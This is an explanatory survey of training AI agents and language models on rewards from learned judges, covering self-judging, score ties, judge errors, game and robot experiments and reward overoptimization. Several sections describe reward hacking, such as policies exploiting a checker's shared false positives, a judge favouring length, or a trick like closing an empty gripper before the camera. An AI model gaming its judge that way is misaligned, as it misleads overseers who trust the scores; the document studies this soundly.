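A model can learn from a judge no better informed than itself if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines a positive *generation–verification gap* as verification accuracy, the model's success in identifying a correct answer among n candidates, being higher than generation accuracy, the chance that a single answer is correct. With simple voting, the gap was positive on three test sets in that paper, where the most common of 32 answers was correct more often than a single answer was on average.

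Voting also shows why such a gap closes. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time and spreads its failures over twelve wrong answers, each with a 5% chance. Among 32 attempts, the right answer will almost always be the most common. If training rewards agreement with the most common answer, the model can go from 40% to nearly 100% on this problem without any outside information. Its answers then all agree, so further voting can't improve it.

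Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, tried a more general version. They froze a copy of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, used the copy as judge, and trained the original on its verdicts. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions that come with lists of grading criteria, the trained model's score rose from 32.2 to 44.5, as graded by a larger model that had no part in the training. On each of four test sets, the best judge with 7 to 30 billion parameters beat the frozen copy by less than 2 points. The trained model therefore ended up much better at answering questions than its own judge, a clear case of a weaker model training a stronger one.

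Grad2Reward also gains from dividing each verdict's reward among the words of the answer, according to how strongly each word influenced the judge. Plain GRPO, with one reward for the whole answer, reached 39.5. (A later comparison in the paper lists 32.2 for plain GRPO, but that is the untrained model's score.) Another source of the gain is the grading criteria, which came with the datasets. A criterion might require an answer to mention that iron tablets can upset the stomach. The judge only has to check whether the answer mentions this, and the policy learns a medical fact that neither model needed to know. In terms of the bound, a frozen copy of the policy adds no information, because $I(X;Z_0\mid Z_0)=0$, but the criteria do.

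Judging and answering are also partly separate skills. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to judge its own solutions made it better at producing solutions, on several benchmarks about as much as ordinary training did. Training it to produce solutions did not make it better at judging them. This suggests one way progress could stop. The policy improves but its ability to judge does not, and eventually the judge can no longer tell which of two attempts is better.

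A model can be too weak to learn much from its own feedback. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tests models on "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which. A model with four billion parameters that learned from its own feedback improved on puzzles with two or three characters, but it could not progress to six or eight without the true answers. A model with one billion parameters often revised correct solutions into wrong ones. The information bound can't explain these failures, because the text of a puzzle determines its answer. Checking a solution only requires going through the statements one by one, but a model that does this badly gives itself bad feedback.

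*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), by Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, compared a dozen judges on medical, legal and financial tasks, using three leading models as the reference standard. Judges that agreed more often with the reference did not always train better policies. GPT oss 20B agreed with the reference more often than the expensive Grok 4.20 did, but on the medical tasks the policy it trained scored 0.37, against 0.46 with Grok. The inexpensive Gemma 4 26B trained a policy that scored 0.45. Averaged over all the tasks, training with Gemma produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best judge in each comparison. Grading a thousand medical tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the reference models. Plesner and colleagues singled out Gemma after seeing the results, and they never trained a policy on a reference model's verdicts, so it is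 unknown how much better such a policy would have been.

Two of Plesner and colleagues' policies, however, got worse with training. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy ended well below its starting score when the judge was LFM2 24B, which had the lowest agreement. An eight-billion-parameter model also ended below its starting score when its own untrained version was the judge, although that judge agreed with the reference models about as well as Gemma 4 26B did on the harder tasks. Self-judging worked in Grad2Reward, but the two experiments differed in model, training method and how the judge read the criteria, and Plesner and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. A good agreement score beforehand therefore doesn't guarantee that self-judging will work.

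### When every attempt gets the same score

GRPO learns by comparing several attempts at the same task, so it needs their scores to differ. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight attempts, of which six score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The average is 0.675, and GRPO converts each 0.8 into +0.47, the 0.6 into −0.28 and the 0 into −2.56. Training strongly discourages the failed attempt and mildly encourages the six tied attempts equally, even if some of them are far better than others. Of the 28 possible pairs of attempts, 15 (53.6%) are ties. If all eight had scored 0.8, every difference from the average would be zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the group.

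Pass-or-fail verdicts make this more likely as the judge grows easier to satisfy. If the judge accepts each attempt with the same independent probability, the chance that a group of eight teaches nothing follows directly, as does the average information in one verdict:

| Share of attempts the judge accepts | Chance that all eight get the same verdict | Information in one verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 1.00 bit |
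| 90% | 43% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 92% | 0.08 bits |

The same figures apply to a judge that rejects 90% or 99% of attempts. A policy can therefore stall whether the judge rejects all of its attempts or accepts all of them. If the judge accepts them all, it no longer detects any faults, but the policy may still not have mastered the task.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a language model for 150 steps on each of several rewards and used an exact checking program to measure its true score, which started at 0.731. With a reward that looked only at the final outcome, 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal, and the true score ended at 0.714, within the margin of error of where it began. With a language model as judge, only 26 steps gave no signal, and the true score on new tasks rose to 0.865. Two runs trained directly on the exact program's score reached an average of 0.871.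 Although the judge's scores were a model's opinion and the outcome check was a fixed test, the policy learned more from the judge because its scores distinguished between attempts. By the end, the judge was giving full marks to the policy's work on the training tasks, so the policy had little more to learn from it.

Finer scores are one way to break ties. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared judges that answered true or false to each criterion with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings measured and produced better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons. The second result is weak evidence, since a fair coin would do at least as well 23% of the time. The breakdown by judge is more informative, with ratings producing better policies in seven of eight comparisons for the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, but in only three of eight for a judge with three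 billion parameters. Ratings didn't consistently make judges more accurate, and GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate in all four settings where the researchers checked it. Since its ratings still usually produced better policies, the ability to rank attempts at the same task may matter more for training than getting each verdict right.

Asking the judge about all the criteria in one call is cheaper, but it produced more ties in seven of eight settings, and the resulting policies did better in only six of 16 comparisons.

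Li and colleagues make a case for coarse verdicts that seems to conflict with these results. Suppose a task has a hundred equally good answers. If every attempt is good, a reward for matching one reference answer still comes up only about once in a hundred attempts, and carries about 0.08 bits. A reward for any good answer can carry up to 1 bit, none of it about which good answer the policy gave. Running a software repair has this advantage over comparing its text with a reference. But the argument is against distinctions that don't matter. If some accepted answers are better than others, a finer score can show the policy which ones, provided that the judge can tell them apart.

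### Random errors and consistent errors

Judges also make mistakes, and the harm depends more on the pattern of the mistakes than on their number. Suppose the judge at the door knows which side the correct button is on, but each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. An agent that collects nine verdicts on the same press and goes with the majority will be misled less than once in a thousand times, so it can still learn the full bit. Now suppose the verdicts never vary, but there is a 10% chance that the judge has the wrong side fixed in its weights. Asking it again doesn't help, because the answer is always the same. Such a judge carries only 0.53 bits, and agents that train on it open the door on the first press 45% of the time on average, because they do so half the time when the judge is right and never when it is wrong.

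Training averages out random errors in much the same way, but over many different attempts. If verdicts are wrong at random 10% of the time, a good attempt earns an average of 0.9 and a bad one 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so the policy needs more attempts, but it still learns to prefer the good one. If the judge makes the same mistake about every attempt of a certain kind, however, further training reinforces the error.

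Li and colleagues report that a very inconsistent judge can still be useful. They had a judge score 1,000 responses 16 times each against lists of criteria, and all the verdicts stayed the same across the 16 rounds for only 24% of the responses. Training with this judge still gave strong results on kinds of task outside the training data, but they describe these results only in words and don't compare them with results from training on a more consistent judge.

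The figure of 24% also sounds worse than it is. If a response has five criteria, 16 scorings produce 80 verdicts. Even if each verdict had a 98% chance of matching the usual one, all 80 would match only about 20% of the time. Li and colleagues instead explain the result by arguing that the noise affects distinctions the reward ignores, since a response earned a reward only if it met every criterion. This can't be entirely right, because one wrong verdict on an otherwise perfect response changes its reward from 1 to 0. A simpler explanation is that the errors average out over many responses, which works only if they don't lean in a particular direction.

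Another of their experiments shows how a judge can learn a consistent error. They trained a judge to recognise correct solutions in mathematics, code and logic, but by accident all the correct examples came from a Gemini model and all the incorrect ones from a MiMo model. Gemini's answers were longer and more detailed, so the judge learned to prefer length and style, and would have rewarded an agent for writing at length. The judge's training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test levelled off, and its written reasoning looked as careful as before. Balancing the sources fixed the problem.

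Rerunning a judge can reveal its random errors, but finding its consistent errors requires comparing its verdicts with a better standard. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training on a weak judge, which agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76–82% of verdicts, with training on a strong judge, which agreed on 92%. With the weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end. Random errors would have slowed learning but wouldn't be expected to reverse it, so the policy probably learned to exploit consistent false positives from the weak judge, which drove training away from the task.

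### What gets a stalled agent moving again

A stalled agent may need information that its judge lacks, or it may need help using what it already has. In *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, Wu, Yu and Yin (2026) tested several kinds of help on a language model that had stopped improving at software repair. They gave it two real bugs from open-source Python projects and let it revise its code for ten rounds without access to the tests that would decide whether the repair worked. It settled on code that ran but failed some of those tests. They repeated this five times for each bug, then continued from each stalled version with different feedback.

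| Feedback after the stall | Share of hidden tests passed, first bug | Share of hidden tests passed, second bug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.143 | 0.400 |
| General advice | 0.143 | 0.400 |
| Feedback that did not match the problem | 0.137 | 0.400 |
| A report of the error | 0.469 | 0.520 |
| A diagnosis of the cause | not tested | 1.000 |

General advice often led the model to rewrite much of its code without passing any more tests. Error reports helped with the first bug, but with the second they sometimes led to a full repair and sometimes made the code worse. The diagnosis worked all five times, perhaps partly because it contained more information and partly because the model didn't have to infer the cause from the symptoms. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Wu, Yu and Yin also chose the two bugs after seeing which ones gave an informative contrast between kinds of feedback,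 so the results show what can happen but not how often.

None of this feedback was a reward, and a pass-or-fail verdict on a repair would have carried at most 1 bit of information. Judges can write explanations as well as scores, and Zhang, Li and colleagues found that a single round of written advice from a judge improved a policy's answers by 1.1 to 22.8 points in eight settings, without further training. The judge had the grading criteria and the policy did not, so some of the gain came from the judge giving the policy information it lacked.

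Wu, Yu and Yin also studied an agent that learned by ordinary reinforcement learning in a simple grid world, where it had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The reward came from the world itself, not a judge. After 50,000 steps the agent had never succeeded, and another 100,000 steps made no difference. The reward was accurate, but every attempt failed, so the agent had no successes to learn from. Schaul's condition that experience be broad enough covers this case.

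The researchers then let the agent copy examples from an expert program that knew where everything was. After 1,000 examples, it still never succeeded, even with another 100,000 steps of its own practice. After 10,000 examples, it succeeded in 16% of attempts before further practice and 21% after the same number of steps. After 20,000 examples, it succeeded in 70% of attempts before further practice and 66% after, so the reward preserved most of the skill but did not improve it.

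## What have agents learned when a model judged their success?

Agents have learned to put out campfires in a video game, drop tissues into a box and install software while a learned model supplied their rewards. Once the model began supplying rewards, none of these agents trained on the true outcomes of their attempts. Reported performance improved in every case, but some of the figures come from the same model that supplied the rewards, which makes them hard to interpret.

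Suppose an agent truly succeeds in a share p of its attempts. If the judge accepts a share s of the successes and a share f of the failures, the share it accepts overall is

$$A = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures, and the share of attempts it accepts rises from 30% to 80% during training. If its error rates have not changed, true success has risen from 14% to 86%, a larger gain than the rise in acceptance. But if training has made the agent's failures look more like successes, so that the judge now accepts 70% of them, true success has risen only to 50%. The acceptance rate is the same in both cases, so someone has to measure success another way to tell them apart.

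### Learning a new game from video scores

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that plays three-dimensional video games as a person would, using images of the screen to choose keystrokes and mouse movements, with no access to the game's internal state. The agent is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter language models, which the team first trained on recordings of people playing.

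The main reinforcement learning stage came next. Each task consisted of a saved point in a game, a written instruction and a verifier, which is a function that checked whether the agent had followed the instruction. People suggested most of the tasks, and the team removed any that a person couldn't finish in the time allowed. SIMA 2's basic skills therefore came from human examples and fixed checks. The team kept some games out of this stage, including ASKA, a Viking survival game in which the player gathers resources and builds a village.

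In ASKA, SIMA Team replaced the verifiers with a Gemini model as the judge. Each round of training starts with an instruction that suits the agent's current situation, such as "Gather the berries". The agent attempts it in the game, and the Gemini model rates a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as a success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts, and the next round starts with the updated agent. The team doesn't specify how the training uses the scores.

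A judge has a practical advantage here because it can rate an agent on any instruction that someone can put into words. Commercial games rarely let outside programs read their internal state, so the team's ordinary tests in these games are programs that look for particular text on the screen. Someone has to write a new test for each new kind of task, and some tasks never produce any text.

The judge follows a rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it did so directly, without unnecessary actions. The team tuned the prompt on a small set of videos until the scores matched people's choices about which of two attempts was better. These comparisons show whether the judge ranks attempts as people do, but not which score marks the start of success, and the team doesn't report how often an attempt that scored 50 had succeeded. The directness criterion also brings back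 a little of what Silver and Sutton objected to in human ratings, because whether a detour was unnecessary is partly an opinion about how to play, rather than a question about consequences, such as whether a fire is out.

Gemini judges these games much better than it plays them. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks in the ten training environments, and the stronger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. But Gemini can see in a video whether a campfire is still burning, so the agent can learn which keys put it out even if Gemini doesn't know.

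### Did anyone but Gemini measure the gain?

SIMA Team first gave the agent a fixed set of tasks, so that any improvement would come from practice and not a change in the tasks. The tasks included going to the rain collector, opening the menu of the workshop hut and sleeping in the shelter. At the start, the agent scored 50 or more on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds, it scored at least 50 on all of them, and its average score passed that of people who had played ASKA for several hours.

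Gemini gave all of these scores, including the human ones. An average above the human reference doesn't show that the agent plays better than experienced people. The rubric rewards directness, and a person who looks around before walking to the berries may lose points for it. Unlike the people, the agent also trained on these tasks with Gemini as the judge.

The team had an independent way to measure the gain. Earlier in the report, it tested SIMA 2 in ASKA with programs that read on-screen text, and it recruited people who had never played the game for comparison. They succeeded on about 32% of their first attempts at a sample of 25 tasks. But the team does not report how the self-improved agents did on any of these tests.

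In the full version of the experiment, a second Gemini model chose the tasks. The team prompted this task setter to focus on skills that help a player progress, such as crafting, building and gathering resources. The task setter also received the judge's results, so it could assign more practice where the agent was weak. ASKA's crafting menu is unlike those in the training games, and SIMA 2 struggled with it until the task setter assigned it practice. The judge therefore influences what the agent practises as well as what it learns from each attempt. If the judge overrated the agent's building, the task setter might assign less building practice.

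This agent's evaluation did not depend on Gemini's scores. A person gave it instructions that led through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of tools and buildings a player needs to summon the first villager. The agent built a shelter within an hour and got much further than the original SIMA 2 or its predecessor, SIMA 1. The game's rules determine what a shelter requires, so a lenient judge could not have produced this result. It is the best evidence that SIMA 2 learned something real from Gemini's scores. However, the demonstration covers only one sequence of goals, a person chose each instruction, and the team gives no success rate.

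### Practice inside generated worlds

In ASKA, Gemini judged events in a game that programmers had written. SIMA Team then ran the same loop in worlds generated by Genie 3, a Google DeepMind world model that creates a scene from a text description or an opening image and continues it in real time as the player presses keys. The scenes were photorealistic, and the team trained the agent in urban ones and tested it in natural ones. Most tasks were to find something, such as a lollipop in a candy store or a red mushroom in the wild.

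Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more out of 100. They also rose on most of the natural tasks, which the agent had not practised, so it is unlikely that the agent had just memorised the training scenes. But Gemini appears to have given these scores too, and a habit that it overrates could carry over to new scenes as easily as a real skill. A program can't easily check whether the agent succeeded, since Genie 3 outputs images and not a list of objects and their positions. People could have judged the videos, as five raters per video did in some of SIMA 2's other tests. SIMA Team call the experiment preliminary.

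*VLA-RFT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) and *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies in generated video but tested them in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks. Both started with vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. During training, a learned video model predicted the result of each movement.

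In VLA-RFT, the policy proposes several sequences of movements from the same starting image, and the video model predicts the frames that would follow each one. The reward is higher the closer those frames are to an expert's demonstration, based on both pixel differences and a measure of how different the images look. The paper calls this a verified reward, but it doesn't check whether the robot did the task. As with SWE-RL's patches, an unusual solution would earn a low reward even if it worked.

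Li, Ding and colleagues compared three versions of the reward. The first rewarded movements close to the expert's, without using the video model, and added only 1.1 percentage points to the success rate. The second compared the predicted frames with the expert's real footage and did moderately better. The third ran both the agent's and the expert's movements through the video model, compared the two predictions, and added 4.5 points. A world model's errors matter less when the reward depends only on differences between its predictions. If the model blurs the gripper in every clip, for example, the blur appears in both predictions and does little harm.

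Training for 400 steps with this third reward raised average success in LIBERO from 86.6% to 91.1%. The starting policy had already trained for 150,000 steps by imitating experts, five times as many as an earlier version that reached 77.5%. The new training also raised success when the researchers moved objects or the robot's arm away from their usual positions, but the policy remained fragile. When they moved the target by up to five centimetres, success went from 44.8% to 51.5%. Li, Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a reward for resembling the expert limits the policy's ability to find better strategies than the expert's.

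HaWMPO uses a judge in the full sense, a reward model that predicts from the generated frames whether the robot has completed the task. Its starting policy was much weaker than VLA-RFT's because it was trained on only one expert demonstration of each LIBERO task. The video model generates eight frames at a time, starting from its own latest frames, so its mistakes can accumulate. The reward model might then reward the robot for a success that appears only because of errors in the video.

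To reduce this risk, Chen and colleagues trained another model to estimate how unreliable each clip is. It learned from clips that the video model had generated for recorded movements, where the researchers could compare the prediction with what the camera had really shown. If H is the unreliability score, from 0 to 1, and R is the reward model's original reward, the policy receives

$$\hat R = (1-\alpha H)\,R$$

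The number α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.3, a clip that scores 0.5 for unreliability keeps 85% of its reward.

People looked at 50 of the generated clips and marked 18 as hallucinated, meaning they showed something that would not really have happened. Given a random hallucinated clip and a random clip that was not hallucinated, the unreliability model would score the hallucinated one worse about 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality did so only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In this small sample, clips that looked better were not more likely to get the physics right.

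HaWMPO's final policy succeeded in 63.7% of attempts on three groups of LIBERO tasks, up from 48.7%. Most of the gain came from practising in generated video with the reward model, since the same method without the unreliability penalty reached 60.9%. The penalty helped on two groups of tasks and slightly hurt on the third. A stronger penalty would have helped there too, but Chen and colleagues learned this from success rates on the same tasks. They say in one place that they chose the penalty's strength, α, separately for each group and in another that they kept it at 0.3 throughout. The averages they report match the fixed value.

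Chen and colleagues also tested on a physical G1 robot, which had to put a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand. The starting policy succeeded in 27 of 40 trials and the trained policy in 32. Two equally good policies would differ by five or more successes about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of improvement, and Chen and colleagues call it preliminary. Still, the test used real objects, and the policy had practised only in generated video. The video model stayed frozen throughout, whereas WoVR, the earlier method HaWMPO builds on, updates its model as the policy changes.

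### Rewards learned from recordings

A learned reward can come from predicting recorded rewards rather than from a judgment about what success looks like. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), gets its rewards from a predictor trained on recorded play of the game Minecraft. Training has three phases. First, a world model learns from video and recorded actions to predict what appears on the screen next. Second, the system learns to imitate the recorded play and to predict the rewards that went with it. Third, the policy practises on imagined rollouts that start from recorded situations, and the predictor supplies the reward at every step.

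Two features of the third phase limit the damage that a bad prediction can do. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of itself that only imitates the recordings, and so near situations for which the world model has some data. Training also uses only whether an imagined outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much, so a very optimistic prediction has no more effect than a slightly optimistic one.

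The test was whether the agent could find a diamond in Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions in a row. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do this without practising in the game. They also report that, with a hundredth of the data, it did much better than an earlier OpenAI agent that learned from recordings. A diamond is an item in the game, so Minecraft's rules, not the reward predictor, determined whether the agent had found one.

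Dreamer 4's predecessor, DreamerV3, also found diamonds, but it learned from its own play. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every DreamerV3 agent trained in Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, without any human data. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings instead, which is most useful where live practice is slow or dangerous, as with robots.

### Predicting whether a script will work

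Dreamer 4's world model predicts the consequences of an action in detail. A language model can also predict a single outcome directly from the text of a proposal. *PIPER* (Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train a model to install software projects. The model receives information about a Python project and has one attempt to write a script that installs everything the project needs, with no feedback from the computer.

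The usual reward would come from running each script in its own isolated container, a sealed-off environment on the computer, and training at scale can require hundreds of these at once. Kovrigin and colleagues avoided the cost by asking GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, to predict what would happen. It estimated whether the script would run to the end without an error and how many of the project's imports, the outside packages that its code loads, would still be missing. The reward was

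$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if there is no script} \\ 0 & \text{if GPT-4.1 predicts an error} \\ \max\left(1-\dfrac{n}{100},\,0\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where n is the predicted number of missing imports. This is prejudgement, since nobody has run the script.

Real outcomes did contribute before this stage. Kovrigin and colleagues studied 40 scripts by another model, GPT-4o, only two of which had worked, and added the common failures, such as leaving out packages that a project needs for testing, to the judge's instructions. They also first trained some versions of the policy on 2,500 scripts from a larger model, keeping only scripts that had run without an error.

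For the final evaluation, they ran the scripts. The starting model was Qwen3-8B, with eight billion parameters.

| Training | Projects set up correctly per run, out of 329 | Projects in a second collection set up within five tries, out of 420 | General command-line tasks solved within ten tries, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 32 | 8 |
| Judged practice only | 11.8 | 77 | 9 |
| Example scripts only | 13.0 | 98 | 2 |
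| Example scripts, then judged practice | 19 | 103 | 4 |

Judged practice alone more than quadrupled the number of projects that the model set up correctly. After the example scripts, it added another six, which put the model level with GPT-4o. The numbers are still low, since 19 out of 329 is less than 6%, but Kovrigin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult projects. The policy had practised on 228 of them. Its gains held up on the 96 that they set aside, and on the second collection, which shares no projects with the first and uses a different test of success. Practice on one-shot scripts barely changed the results in the last column, where a model works through a task in many steps.

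Kovrigin and colleagues also tried giving the judge information about each project, or tools to explore it, but neither made a noticeable difference. This suggests that the policy mostly learned general good practice for writing such scripts, which GPT-4.1 already knew, rather than facts about particular projects. They expect running the scripts during training to work even better, but they didn't compare the two, so it's unknown how much performance they lost by using the judge instead.

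### What the successful cases have in common

| System | Source of consequences in training | Source of reward | Who or what measured the result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2, fixed tasks in ASKA | The game | Gemini's score | Gemini | From under a quarter of tasks at 50 or above to all of them |
| SIMA 2, Gemini's own tasks in ASKA | The game | Gemini's score | A person instructed the agent, and the game determined what it could build | Built a shelter within an hour, much further than before |
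| SIMA 2 in Genie 3 | A world model | Gemini's score | Apparently Gemini | Often 25 points or more on practised tasks, and higher scores on most new ones |
| VLA-RFT | A video model | Similarity to an expert's demonstration | The LIBERO simulator | 86.6% to 91.1% |
| HaWMPO | A video model | A reward model, with a penalty for unreliable video | The LIBERO simulator and a physical robot | 48.7% to 63.7% in simulation, 27 to 32 of 40 trials on the robot |
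| Dreamer 4 | A world model | A predictor trained on recorded rewards | Minecraft | First diamonds from recorded data alone |
| PIPer | GPT-4.1's prediction | A formula applied to that prediction | Real runs of the scripts | 2.6 to 11.8 projects out of 329, or 13.0 to 19 after example scripts |

In the bottom four rows, performance improved on a final measurement that didn't depend on the model that supplied the reward, so the gains are real in at least some cases. SIMA 2 has the most general judge and the most impressive scores, but most of its evidence comes from that judge. The hour in ASKA supports the claim that SIMA 2 learned useful skills, but it doesn't confirm the size of the gains in Gemini's scores.

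People already know how to do all of these tasks. A judge trained on human writing, images and video can be expected to recognise a gathered berry or a correct install command, and these experiments didn't require it to recognise a good strategy that people would have missed. The results are therefore evidence that agents can learn from judged rewards, but they hardly test Silver and Sutton's claim about a ceiling. Dreamer 4 might have been able to go further, because the game's recorded rewards, unlike an expert's example, don't favour a particular way of playing. Even so, it found diamonds, which experienced players do in about 20 minutes.

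Success in these tasks also shows up quickly and in a form the judge can examine. For example, a campfire goes out on the screen, and headphones stay on a stand or fall off it. PIPer is a partial exception because GPT-4.1 never saw a result, but reading an install command is often enough to tell whether it will work.

Most of the agents were already fairly capable when the judged training started, because they had learned from human play, expert demonstrations or verified practice. The exception is the version of PIPer that had no example scripts. Its starting model set up less than 1% of the projects correctly, so a reward for complete success would almost always have been zero, as it was for the agent that never reached its goal in the grid world. But about 35 of its 329 scripts ran to the end, and the formula gave partial credit for each import that such a script resolved. The judge could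 therefore give slightly better scripts higher scores long before the model had written a good one.

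## How does training on a judge's verdicts drift away from the task?

Most of the agents that learned successfully from judged rewards could already do part of the task, and the results of their attempts were easy to see. On harder tasks, or after longer training, the reward can keep rising while true success stalls or falls. Someone who sees only the attempts' scores and the judge's explanations may not notice. This gap can come from the judge's error rate, too much training, a shortcut the judge learned, updates to the judge, or a generated world. A check that reveals one of these problems can miss another.

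### False positives on hard tasks

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures. How much its approval means depends on how often the agent succeeds:

| True success rate | Share of attempts the judge accepts | Share of accepted attempts that are failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 14% | 32% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 98% |

The judge's error rates are the same in every row. When the agent almost never succeeds, the 5% of failures that the judge accepts outnumber the successes. At a true success rate of 1%, an agent trained to copy its accepted attempts would mostly copy failures.

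GRPO also learns from rejected attempts, so random mistakes by the judge slow training but don't change what the model eventually learns. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites a result showing that this holds as long as the judge is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one.

A trick that fools the judge every time does more harm. Suppose the accepted 5% of failures all use the same trick, such as closing an empty gripper in front of the camera. The trick earns 1.0 and a real success earns 0.95, so training prefers the trick. In a simple model of training, the share $p_i$ of each kind of attempt depends on its reward $r_i$ and the amount of training t:

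$$p_i(t)=\frac{p_i(0)\,e^{r_i t}}{\sum_j p_j(0)\,e^{r_j t}}$$

An agent that starts with 1% true success improves at first, because real successes earn much more than ordinary failures. But its true success peaks at about 12.5% and then falls towards zero. The judge accepts about 95% of its attempts at the peak, and the acceptance rate keeps rising towards 100%. An agent that starts at 50% reaches about 93% true success before declining. This difference may be one reason judged training has worked best for agents that were already fairly capable.

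*Wrong the Same Way* tested how much it matters that one trick works on many tasks. For each of 64 questions, a checker accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. The researchers kept the false-positive rate fixed and varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. The more questions shared it, the more the trained model exploited the checker, in three training setups and at every learning rate at which training converged. The size of the training steps also affected whether the model moved towards the wrong answers or away from them. The effect of sharing disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model, which suggests that it came from practice on one question carrying over to others.

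In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent practised a task called Assemble-Nut with a vision-language model as its judge. The judge's rewards rose during training, but the agent never completed the task, because the judge often signalled success too early.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, trained agents on three games that rarely gave rewards, and added rewards from models that compared the agent's play with written instructions. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to grab a key and escape from a room, agents earned these added rewards even for falling off cliffs. Across the three games, agents trained with two such reward models scored 41% and 49% below an agent that earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. An agent with neither kind of extra reward scored 28% below the agent with the bonus, so adding the learned rewards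 made performance worse. The reward models were much simpler than current judges, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of very difficult tasks may exaggerate the harm.

They also found that removing the reward from some correct places did less damage than adding small rewards in wrong places. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) had found the same asymmetry when it flipped rewards at random, with performance falling sharply as false positives increased. If a judge misses half of all successes but never accepts a failure, successes still earn 0.5 on average and failures earn nothing. False positives reward the agent for doing something other than the task. Random false positives may be harmless after enough training, but an agent with limited practice may never train for that long.

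Newer judges still score some attempts too high and others too low. *RoboReward* (2026) found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data, gave a robot only 2 points out of 5 for successfully pulling a drawer open.

The simplest outside check is for a person to look at attempts the judge accepted. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, and the judge accepts all of those plus 5% of the failures. Ten accepted attempts will then contain more than eight failures on average. Ten attempts drawn at random from the full set would contain no false positive about 60% of the time, so a random sample can easily miss the problem. *VLAW* (2026), a method for training robot policies, used 40 hand-labelled attempts to show that its judge accepted too many failures when asked for a simple yes or no.

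### Training past the peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy optimises for a learned reward. Collecting human ratings throughout was too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, the *gold* model, in place of people. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model for a proxy's score while tracking the gold score.

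They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. To measure how far the policy had moved from its starting point, they used the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same answers. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n−1)/n, so it grows slowly as n increases. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

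$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\quad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

In both formulas, α represents the early gains and β how quickly further optimisation erodes them, though their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. A policy with six billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

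Simple random noise in the proxy would not produce these curves. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that the proxy scores two points above average will then tend to have a gold score one point above average. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise. Since it fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise did not fit these assumptions or the proxies had other kinds of error. A consistent error like the empty gripper would explain the fall, since the policy could find more answers with that error the longer it trained.

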